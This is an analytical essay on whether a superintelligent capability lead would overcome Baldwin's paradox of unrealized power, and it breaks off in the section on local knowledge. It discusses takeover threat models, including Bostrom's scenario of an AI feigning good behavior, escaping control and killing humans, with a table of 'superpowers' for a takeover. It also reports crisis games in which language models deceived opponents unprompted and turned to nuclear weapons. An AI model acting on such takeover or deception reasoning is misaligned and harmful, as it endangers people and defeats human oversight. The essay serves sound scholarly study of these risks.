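# Would a superintelligent advantage escape the paradox of unrealized power?

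## The paradox of unrealized power and the claim about superintelligence

Actors with great resources often fail to get their way against actors with few. The political scientist David Baldwin named this the paradox of unrealized power in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). His most painful example was the American defeat in Vietnam. In the same years, he noted, Arab governments defied the United States with impunity, and tiny Israel had a large influence on American foreign policy.

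Newer writing asks whether artificial intelligence could end such failures. Proponents think it could, given a large enough capability lead (the margin by which one actor's AI is better than its rivals'). They expect the actor with that lead to judge better, know more, persuade better and need fewer people. Skeptics name four obstacles that they do not expect intelligence to remove. The first is the resolve of people who would rather suffer heavily than give in, and who deny a conqueror legitimacy (a right to their obedience). The others are rivals who arm or ally against the strongest actor, nuclear retaliation, and friction, Carl von Clausewitz's word for the accidents, delays and errors that keep a plan from being carried out as intended.

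### Poor play or the wrong game

Baldwin treats power as a relation in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A claim about power therefore needs a scope (what A can get others to do) and a domain (which others A can get to do it). Money, weapons, information and allies are power resources, which A might use to influence others. Conversion turns these resources into control over what others do or over what happens. Baldwin compares judging power resources without a scope and domain to judging whether an architect has enough material without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

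One common explanation for why well-supplied actors fail is that they do not convert their resources into power. In these accounts, the Arabs had tanks but did not know how to use them, and the Americans had bombs but lacked the will. Such accounts mostly blame bad luck, incompetence and timidity, and Baldwin summed up their theme as "he had the cards but played them poorly".

He preferred a different answer: "he had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker." Bombers carrying nuclear weapons may deter an attack on the homeland, but they were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo* at short notice after North Korea seized the American ship in 1968. On this view, the actor may have played perfectly well, and the observer was mistaken to assume that resources suited to one contest would be equally good in another.

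The relevant property is fungibility, which is how easily a resource useful for one purpose can serve another. The owner of an oil field can use money to exchange it for a factory without much trouble, but a state that can deter atomic attack has no comparable way to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. Baldwin thought that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises would rank near the top for fungibility, with two-headed goats and hula hoops near the bottom, and that nothing in politics is nearly as fungible as money is in a market. Some resources help with one goal and hurt another. A nuclear arsenal that protects a country, for example, also hurts its chances of having a citizen become UN Secretary-General.

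Baldwin objected to the conversion explanation mainly because nothing can refute it. An analyst who has badly overrated a country can always blame its defeat on unskilled or weak-willed leaders. He could do so even if he had expected the country to win World War III because it was rich in goats and smog. The explanation also leads analysts to study the wrong party. If A threatens to beat B and B is a masochist, the threat will fail however skillfully A makes it, so studying A's technique won't show why it failed.

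His chief target was a formula that Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, had published in 1975:

Perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

In Cline's formula, C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for the will to pursue a national strategy. Cline scored the United States at 35 and the Soviet Union at 67.5. The second bracket, S + W, multiplies everything in the first, so a state that improved its strategy would gain power over everyone, for every purpose. Many claims about superintelligence likewise treat better strategy as a multiplier of all other capabilities. Baldwin objected that no such all-purpose measure of power exists. Sixteen years after Cline's book, the Soviet Union had dissolved despite scoring nearly twice as high as the United States.

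### What intelligence would repair

If failure comes from using power poorly, the remedy is a more skilled actor, and a superintelligence is more skilled by definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave this debate most of its vocabulary, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025) points out that he also allowed for domain-specific superintelligences, which far outperform people in one field but are of no use outside it.

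Superintelligence would more clearly remedy a lack of skill in using power than a lack of will to use it. A government with a brilliant adviser may still be unwilling to act on the advice, and Bostrom distinguished having an advantage from being willing to use it.

Bostrom's book lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains what each one is for. Bostrom did not write with Baldwin's paradox in mind, and the superpowers match only loosely with the four failures that proponents expect AI to remove.

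| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Failure it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | Misjudgment, and through it the rest |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Misjudgment |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering what people do | Weak persuasion |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Limited manpower; poor local knowledge, if it also yields files |
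| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Limited manpower, poor local knowledge |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Limited manpower |

Of the kinds of knowledge and skill at issue, local knowledge is the one the six cover least. None of them is an understanding of what a particular village, ministry or general wants, though surveillance and stolen files provide information that could help build that understanding. Baldwin would consider this a serious gap, because he held that A's power over B depends on how well what A has matches what B values.

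Under his preferred explanation, proponents also face the harder question of whether intelligence is more like money, which is useful in many contests, or more like a bomber, which is useful in few. He treated skill as a resource that, like any other, suits some contests and not others. He advised presuming that resources have low fungibility and leaving the burden of proof with anyone who claims an exception.

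Joe Carlsmith offers one argument that superintelligence would be an exception in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Humans used their cognitive abilities, along with inherited culture and technology, to build Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine. The human brain has tight limits on cell count, energy and signalling speed, and artificial systems need not share them. Bostrom adds that an AI that was very good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked.

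Carlsmith's examples, though, are feats of engineering in which many people cooperated and the material could not resist. They show broad control over matter but are little evidence of control over unwilling people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, also doubted the general link between intelligence and power. He argued that brains grew far more in the long evolution before humans than in the final step to humans, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse.

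Another objection, from *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), is that Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" in three ways: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of the kind an IQ test aims at, and skill at prediction and planning. Only the first, broad meaning implies all six superpowers. A machine that was superb only at prediction and planning might not be good at conversation. One reader replied that a few features of the mind may account for nearly all human reasoning ability, in which case the three meanings would largely coincide in practice. Nobody in the exchange had evidence to settle that, but Bostrom's own definition uses the broad meaning, so a machine that met it would also be superb at conversation. The definition doesn't establish how far such a machine could move a person who has good reasons to refuse, because that depends on the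 person.

### An advantage that wins by definition

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). An actor with such an advantage escapes the paradox by definition, because if it tried to dominate and failed, it never had the advantage. The paper's own definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents, makes the reasoning even more circular. Bostrom's superpowers raise the same problem to a lesser degree, since he counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

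The substantive claim, which comes before the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, is that a superintelligence would have one. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) gave the first proposition of Bostrom's argument as the claim that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage and will determine the fate of the world. He accepted this provisionally and focused his critique on whether such a system would ever arise. Much of the debate has done the same. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) is an exception and says outright that becoming superintelligent does not mean having a decisive strategic advantage.

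Historical cases can have the same problem. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as proof of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. Others pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried and the local rebels who joined them in large numbers. The first reader replied that winning twice showed the Spaniards had a decisive advantage. But we can't tell from the victories alone how much of the Spaniards' success came from their technological lead, which is the point in dispute.

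The political scientist James Fearon calls the forward-looking version "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about the human level in all areas, but Fearon uses the term to cover superintelligence too.) In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he observes that if a debater may assume the machine has any power that physics permits, the machine can counter every defense and no policy makes sense. He calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder, and suggests first asking what such a machine would struggle to do.

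The useful question is therefore what a capability lead would produce once gained. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proponents' argument. Once AI takes over AI research, a small lead would compound until nobody could catch up. That lead would then yield new weapons and an explosion of production, which would let the leader neutralize its opponents easily. Much of the criticism concerns how the lead arises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that progress may be too continuous for any single step to be decisive, and that rivals may steal the leading model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that victory depends on the size of the gap, not on crossing a threshold of superintelligence. The paradox concerns a later stage, when someone has the lead and tries to use it.

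*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes defining such an advantage as the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than the holder's while the holder continues its own development. This is easier to test than world domination. It is also a much narrower aim, since a power that could halt every rival laboratory might still be unable to run a single foreign city.

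### A ladder of aims

Domination covers aims of very different scope. Five of them, in rough order, are deterring an attack, disarming a rival, holding territory, governing a population, and winning willing support. The later aims generally require more of other people, and the answer to the paradox may be different for them.

Deterrence only requires others to refrain from acting, and poor countries can achieve it. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the American population and a minuscule economy. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop its weapons program.

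Proponents are most confident that superintelligence would let a state disarm a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two kinds of advantage. Some AI-enabled weapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a state's critical infrastructure, would confer sweeping advantages without ending nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counts an advantage as decisive only if it undermines a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to provide such an advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and he compares it to the Gulf War of 1991. There, a coalition with a technological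 lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition deaths and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths.

Iraq is an awkward example for anyone who argues that a military lead can also achieve more ambitious aims. In 1991 the coalition aimed to expel the Iraqi army from Kuwait. In 2003 the United States beat that army again, but it also wanted to decide how Iraqis would live afterwards. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government there or in Afghanistan, and that a lack of military capacity was not the reason. The same kind of lead over the same country was more than enough for the first aim but not for the second, much as Baldwin's account would predict. Proponents can reply that the American lead was in weapons, whereas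 a superintelligence would also bring better judgment and tireless enforcers. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of perfectly obedient robotic police, with AI systems that check every citizen for dissent.

Such a force might govern, but that would not win it willing support, and Weisiger suspects that AI could make support harder to win. He doubts that any wording could persuade people to act against their core interests. Once a population believes that friendly messages come from the enemy's AI, the messages may harden its resistance. The AI's persuasiveness would then be a liability to its owner, like the arsenal in the contest for Secretary-General.

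The ladder leaves out destruction, which may be easier than most of the steps on it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* warns that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), coined "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An actor with that advantage could still be unable to make anyone do what it wants.

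### Who would hold the lead

The holder might be a state or smaller group commanding an obedient AI, or an AI acting for itself. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion partly by this distinction. Proponents of what they call the "dominance doctrine" assume that the operators keep control of the AI, while proponents of the "extinction doctrine" expect them to lose it.

A state brings an army, a treasury and territory to the contest, but its voters, officials and scruples can limit how it uses them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might find that outcome acceptable and so have a decisive advantage, while a democracy with the same weapon would not. The holder may also be one person rather than a state, in which case the contest would begin within that person's own country.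 Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a head of state or the leader of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal to one person.

An AI acting for itself starts with none of the state's assets. In Bostrom's scenario, it has to feign good behavior and escape human control before it can act openly. Sotala points out that it may want only enough room to act on its own, not control of the world. Its advantage is that it can skip the upper rungs, which governments are committed to because they want taxpayers, allies and a working economy. Bostrom's AI might kill the humans at the outset to remove opposition. Such an AI would not aim to govern people or win their consent, provided it no longer needed them to keep its machines running.

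## Misjudgment and the limits of prediction

An actor with a capability lead still has to judge what its opponents can do and how much they will endure. Powerful actors often misjudge both, and superior intelligence seems better suited to removing this cause of failure than any other.

### How powerful actors misjudge

Some misjudgments are about strength. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives two examples. Before the First World War, European leaders believed that railroads and fast-firing artillery gave attackers a decisive advantage, but both helped defenders, and four years of stalemate in the trenches followed. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in bombers and missiles, beliefs known as the "bomber gap" and "missile gap."

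Resolve is harder to judge than strength because nobody can count it. An opponent has good reason to exaggerate its resolve, and may not know how much it has until a war tests it. American planners in the Vietnam War could estimate North Vietnam's troops and guns much better than the losses it would accept.

Leaders also tend to be surer of their beliefs than the evidence warrants, and when time is short they settle on the first ideas that come up. According to AI Frontiers, American officials considered many of their most dangerous options in the first frantic days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and later dropped them. Much of what leaders know comes from subordinates, who soften bad news. In Vietnam, American units under pressure to show progress inflated their counts of enemy dead.

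Better reasoning would help most with overconfidence and hasty fixation, which are faults in handling evidence already available. It might also have helped in 1914, since the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had shown what entrenched troops could do to attackers. A better reasoner would have been less sure that the missile gap existed, but it took satellite photographs of Soviet bases to settle the matter. An AI could get around some of the filtering by reading every field report in the original and noticing when the figures didn't add up. But it could not recover what nobody wrote down, or deduce an opponent's resolve from evidence that fits both a bluff and a real threat.

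In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps is optimistic about the overall effect, describing AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. AI Frontiers expects new misunderstandings. A government can count its rival's ships, but it can't easily tell how good the rival's AI is, or how a test score would translate to performance in battle. The Chinese military already practices for battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other side's AI perceives.

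A state's leaders would also have to follow the AI's advice, and AI Frontiers doubts that any political leader would do so on nuclear war against his own judgment. An AI acting for itself would not have this problem.

### AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

Forecasting contests measure judgment about world events most directly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25. An earlier report from the Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a score of 0.102 for the best language model. The model was 0.017 behind the superforecasters,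 or about a year of progress at the rate models were then improving, and the Institute projected parity for November 2026.

Parity with superforecasters seems to have come sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. The figure was around 15 percent for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the evidence that they have reached parity is weaker.

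Results differ by type of question. ForecastBench generates "dataset questions" automatically from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. These favor a machine that can look up a lot of data and work out how often events usually happen. AI matched the superforecasters on them in May. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern novel, one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on these.

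In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. AI systems have kept improving since then, but the Institute has to compare them with a human score that it statistically extrapolates from older data. The Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

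Another objection is that ForecastBench's market questions give entrants the market's current price, which is itself a forecast, so an entrant could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. The two that came close were Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. Their parity on these questions therefore shows that both are about as good as a market, but not how either would do where no market exists, as in a secret crisis.

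The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of a frozen baseline by having its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. It hides the Pros' answers from the bots. A team of ten Pros then competes against a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
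|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last figure is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), posted on December 1. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

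In Metaculus's spring results, the bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 21 questions that asked for a number. A year earlier they had trailed badly on all three types. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the one on ForecastBench, where AI caught up first on questions about data series. In the spring the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

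Open competitions show similar results. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that a bot was leading the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on August 20, followed by two humans and then two more bots. He has worked with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the result, but the leaderboard is public.

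Few statesmen are as accurate as a superforecaster, so machines at this level could already improve on a typical government's judgment. They would also improve its rivals' judgment. *AI forecasting in 2026 (2026)*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment in which 991 people made forecasts that were 24 to 28 percent more accurate with help from GPT-4 Turbo, which is now a very old model.

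Strategists, though, mostly need to know what an opponent will do if they make a threat, compared with what he will do if they don't. These contests do not test such conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

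Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead about cause. Countries that receive threats may be the ones already close to war, so a forecaster could correctly expect war after a threat even if the threat didn't cause it. To isolate the effect of a decision, the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which is impossible in a real crisis.

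Alexander's other weak spot is AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI solved one by the end of November. The same weakness could matter to a government trying to judge the size of its capability lead.

### Language models in nuclear crisis games

Unlike a company's quarterly sales, an opponent's move in a crisis may be chosen to surprise the forecaster. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, three against copies of themselves and the rest against each other. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have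 to match. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

The models reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs and tried to deceive them without being told to. But threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, and the conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attack was rare, though Payne found that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models. They turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations, according to AI Frontiers.

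Results depended heavily on whether the games had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models without a deadline but only a third with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three quarters. Each model played 12 games, so these results are a poor guide to which model is the better strategist. They do suggest that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another, which makes its behavior harder to predict.

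Because models played both sides, the games can't show whether an AI would judge better than a human leader. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared the two in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the human experts and gave little weight to differences between opponents. Those models are now several generations old, and Payne's are no longer the strongest either. Still, his games show why reading an opponent accurately may not be enough. Neither side backed down even when it believed the other's threats, so the trouble was not simply that each thought the other was bluffing.

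AI Frontiers considers games of this kind a distraction, because no government is likely to let an AI decide on nuclear war. That objection addresses how likely such a war is, but not whether a model that did advise a leader would advise him well. AI Frontiers is more useful on the second question, where it points out that models have no data to learn from about real nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed sides.

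### An opponent who flips a coin

Skeptics also argue that some things would remain unpredictable however good AI became. The simplest case is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose that the second player decides by flipping a fair coin. If the first shows heads with probability *q*, his chance of winning is

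½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*) = ½

whatever *q* is. A perfect mind would win half the time, and so would a child.

Weisiger applies this to war. Armies learn to avoid being predictable by adopting what game theory calls mixed strategies, which choose among several moves at random, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. His example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if the Allied generals had understood sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI might have identified the plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed. He adds that a real AI might have blind spots, which opponents would look for.

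Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, imagines a general who privately chooses his line of attack with a physical randomizer such as a coin. An AI with enough detail about the toss could in principle predict the result, but it has no access to that detail, so it can't anticipate the attack at least until the order goes out. Fearon also considers the possibility that the AI has secretly won over all the generals, but he answers that a machine able to do that would pose far larger problems than a surprise attack.

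Randomness limits how well a defender can guess an attacker's move more than it limits how often he can win. Suppose an attacker picks one of two mountain passes by coin flip, and the defender can hold only the pass where he has put his reserves. However clever he is, he will hold half the time. Now suppose better scouts and faster transport let him move the reserves after a wrong guess and still hold four times in five. He then succeeds 90 percent of the time (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅘), although his guesses are no better. Randomizing also hurts the attacker if one pass is the better route, because he will sometimes have to take the worse one.

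### Small errors that grow

Chaos limits prediction even when no opponent is trying to be unpredictable. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so two starting points that look identical soon lead to different outcomes. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature, to which nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory would be far from Laplace's intellect, because it could never measure the present exactly.

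A simplified pinball table shows how quickly errors grow. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand *L* = 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Suppose our estimate of the ball's path is off sideways by a small distance *d*.

1. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes it at a point where the surface faces in a slightly different direction from the one we expected. The difference is an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
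2. A bounce doubles that error, so the ball leaves in a direction that differs from our prediction by at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least 2*L* × *d*/*R*, which is 5*d*.

Each collision thus multiplies the error by at least five, so after *N* collisions it is at least 5ᴺ × *d*. If we start with an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, twelve collisions enlarge it to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

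The same formula gives the benefit of better instruments. Measuring a million times more precisely divides the starting error by a million. Since the error grows fivefold with each collision, this extends the prediction by only about 8.6 collisions (log 1,000,000 ÷ log 5). Another millionfold improvement adds the same number again, until quantum physics prevents any further precision at around the scale of the atom. More thinking does not help, because the geometry was easy from the start.

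Weather behaves similarly. Heninger and Johnson note that detailed forecasts for the first few days have steadily improved, but beyond about ten days a simulation is less accurate than the historical average for the place and season. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day next May, but the usual rainfall for May is easy to look up. Such averages stay predictable in simple chaotic systems, and a superintelligence might find patterns in them that humans have missed. In other systems, however, the averages drift unpredictably.

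It is much less certain that politics resembles the pinball table. Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and think this likely makes some important human behavior inherently unpredictable. But they say nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain. Fearon argues more directly that politics is hard to predict, because whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year depends on a vast number of interactions that no one can observe, and the number rises steeply the further ahead one looks. The forecasting contests don't contradict him, because their questions mostly resolve within months and the best entrants answer with probabilities. Their results are consistent with a machine that estimates probabilities much better than a human but still can't say what will happen.

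### Problems too hard to compute

A third argument holds that even with perfect information, some problems would take any computer too long to solve. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon cites two works that argue along these lines. In a 2025 working paper for RAND, an American research institute, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon look for limits on superintelligent computers in the laws of physics and in computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* applies computational complexity to finding hidden nuclear forces.

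Such arguments usually start from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks for a way to set *n* true-or-false switches to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and at 300 switches that is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. This is the conjecture that P does not equal NP, and nobody has proved it.

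Many results in the field assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with *n*, as 2 to the power of some constant times *n*. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation that their AI systems had found. P versus NP remains open, so the new methods do not make 3-SAT easy. A running time of 2 to the power of √*n*, for example, would break the hypothesis but still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. But arguments about the limits of AI that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support.

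Even a proof that P does not equal NP would have little bearing on strategy, because it would show only that every method is slow on some cases, and those might be rare and contrived. Chip designers routinely solve 3-SAT-like problems with huge numbers of switches, because real circuits have a structure that programs can exploit. An approximate answer is also often enough. A general can supply his troops by a good route even if it isn't the shortest.

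Hardness would matter more if an opponent could make the typical case hard too. Code-makers try to do this with encryption, but they need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that hard cases are easy to produce on demand. Fearon's mention of Arrow's theorem is better supported, since the theorem needs no unproved assumption. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's preferences over three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions, so no AI will find one that does. However, the theorem restricts how a government could satisfy everyone fairly, which a conqueror may not care about.

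### Control, avoidance and a relative edge

One reply to Heninger and Johnson is that the argument from chaos would also rule out much of what humans have achieved. Humans can't predict a chaotic world far ahead either, yet they have built cities and eradicated smallpox. To show that a superintelligence would do little better, skeptics would need to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this, and they accept that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability. The reply is right that chaos alone doesn't limit a superintelligence to near-human ability.

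Another reply is that a planner can often control what it can't predict. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, so they don't have to calculate twelve bounces ahead. A rod balanced on its end will fall in a direction nobody can foresee, but shaking its base up and down fast enough keeps it upright. Frequent small corrections can replace foresight, and machines can make them much faster than people.

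Control can replace prediction where the planner can act on the system directly and the system doesn't resist. A pinball machine has flippers to redirect the ball, but a government trying to steer another country's politics has to put its own agents, money or troops in place, and the people it is trying to steer will work against them. Control thus replaces the need for foresight with a need for power resources, so a planner that relies on it faces the paradox again.

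A planner can also avoid situations it can't predict, as pinball players keep the ball away from the part of the table where it bounces wildly. A superintelligence that chose its contests this way might fail much less often than human governments do, but partly because it would attempt less. The best advice an AI could have given the United States about Vietnam may have been to stay out. Staying out would have prevented a defeat without achieving what Washington wanted in Vietnam.

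Proponents' best reply is that an AI need only predict better than its rivals, who face the same randomness, chaos and hard problems. The value of this advantage depends on how often the AI can use it. An actor with a 55 percent chance of winning any single contest has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 independent contests of equal weight. Financial trading and many cyber operations allow this kind of repetition, because each loss is small and the next attempt comes soon. The attack through the Ardennes was a one-time gamble, as an attempt to disarm a nuclear rival would be. The odds are worse still for plans in which many steps must all succeed.

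An advantage in skill can also be too small to make up for a lack of resources. A perfect Go player would lose to an average one who began the game with enough extra stones. Proponents can fairly answer that people are giving AI resources such as computers, money and access.

Of the three limits, hardness holds up least well against these replies, because it rests on unproved assumptions about worst cases and constrains rivals equally. Chaos still limits detailed forecasts far ahead. Randomization still limits prediction in any contest where the holder must commit before seeing the opponent's choice and lacks the resources to guard against every option.

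Fearon adds a practical difficulty that none of the replies removes. Engineers can test an AI that runs air traffic against what happens every day, and Metaculus can score a bot on a hundred questions a season. There is no similar record for wars between nuclear powers. The AI would have to rely on simulations built on many assumptions, and its owners could not easily tell whether its forecasts were better than their own or badly misleading. A leader told that an attack had a 95 percent chance of success could check the number only by attacking.

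## Local knowledge

Even an excellent forecaster needs facts to reason from, and outsiders often lack the ones that matter most. An occupying army may know a city's population but not which shopkeeper pays the rebels. How much a superintelligence could do about this depends on why the facts are missing.

### What planners leave out

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of local knowledge in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that nobody could ever give the board that information. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which truck is about to leave half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. It goes out of date quickly, and people can often act on it without being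 able to put it into words.

A market can use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why. A government can't learn whom a village trusts in this way, because no price reflects it.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes what happens when states act only on what they can record. He tells how German foresters, who wanted a predictable yield of timber, replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees did well, but the second grew much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the underbrush and dead wood that fed the soil.

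States simplified forests, and societies, partly because their clerks could track only a limited amount of information. An AI that could track every tree would not need straight rows. But the foresters also didn't know that the underbrush mattered, so they had no reason to measure it. An AI might have noticed the problem sooner if somebody had been collecting data on the soil.

### Informants with their own reasons

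Rebels can hide from an occupier because they look like everyone else. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls this the identification problem in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Residents often know who the rebels are, so the occupier depends on residents to identify them. Informers may be killed if the rebels come back, so people inform mostly where one side has enough control to protect them.

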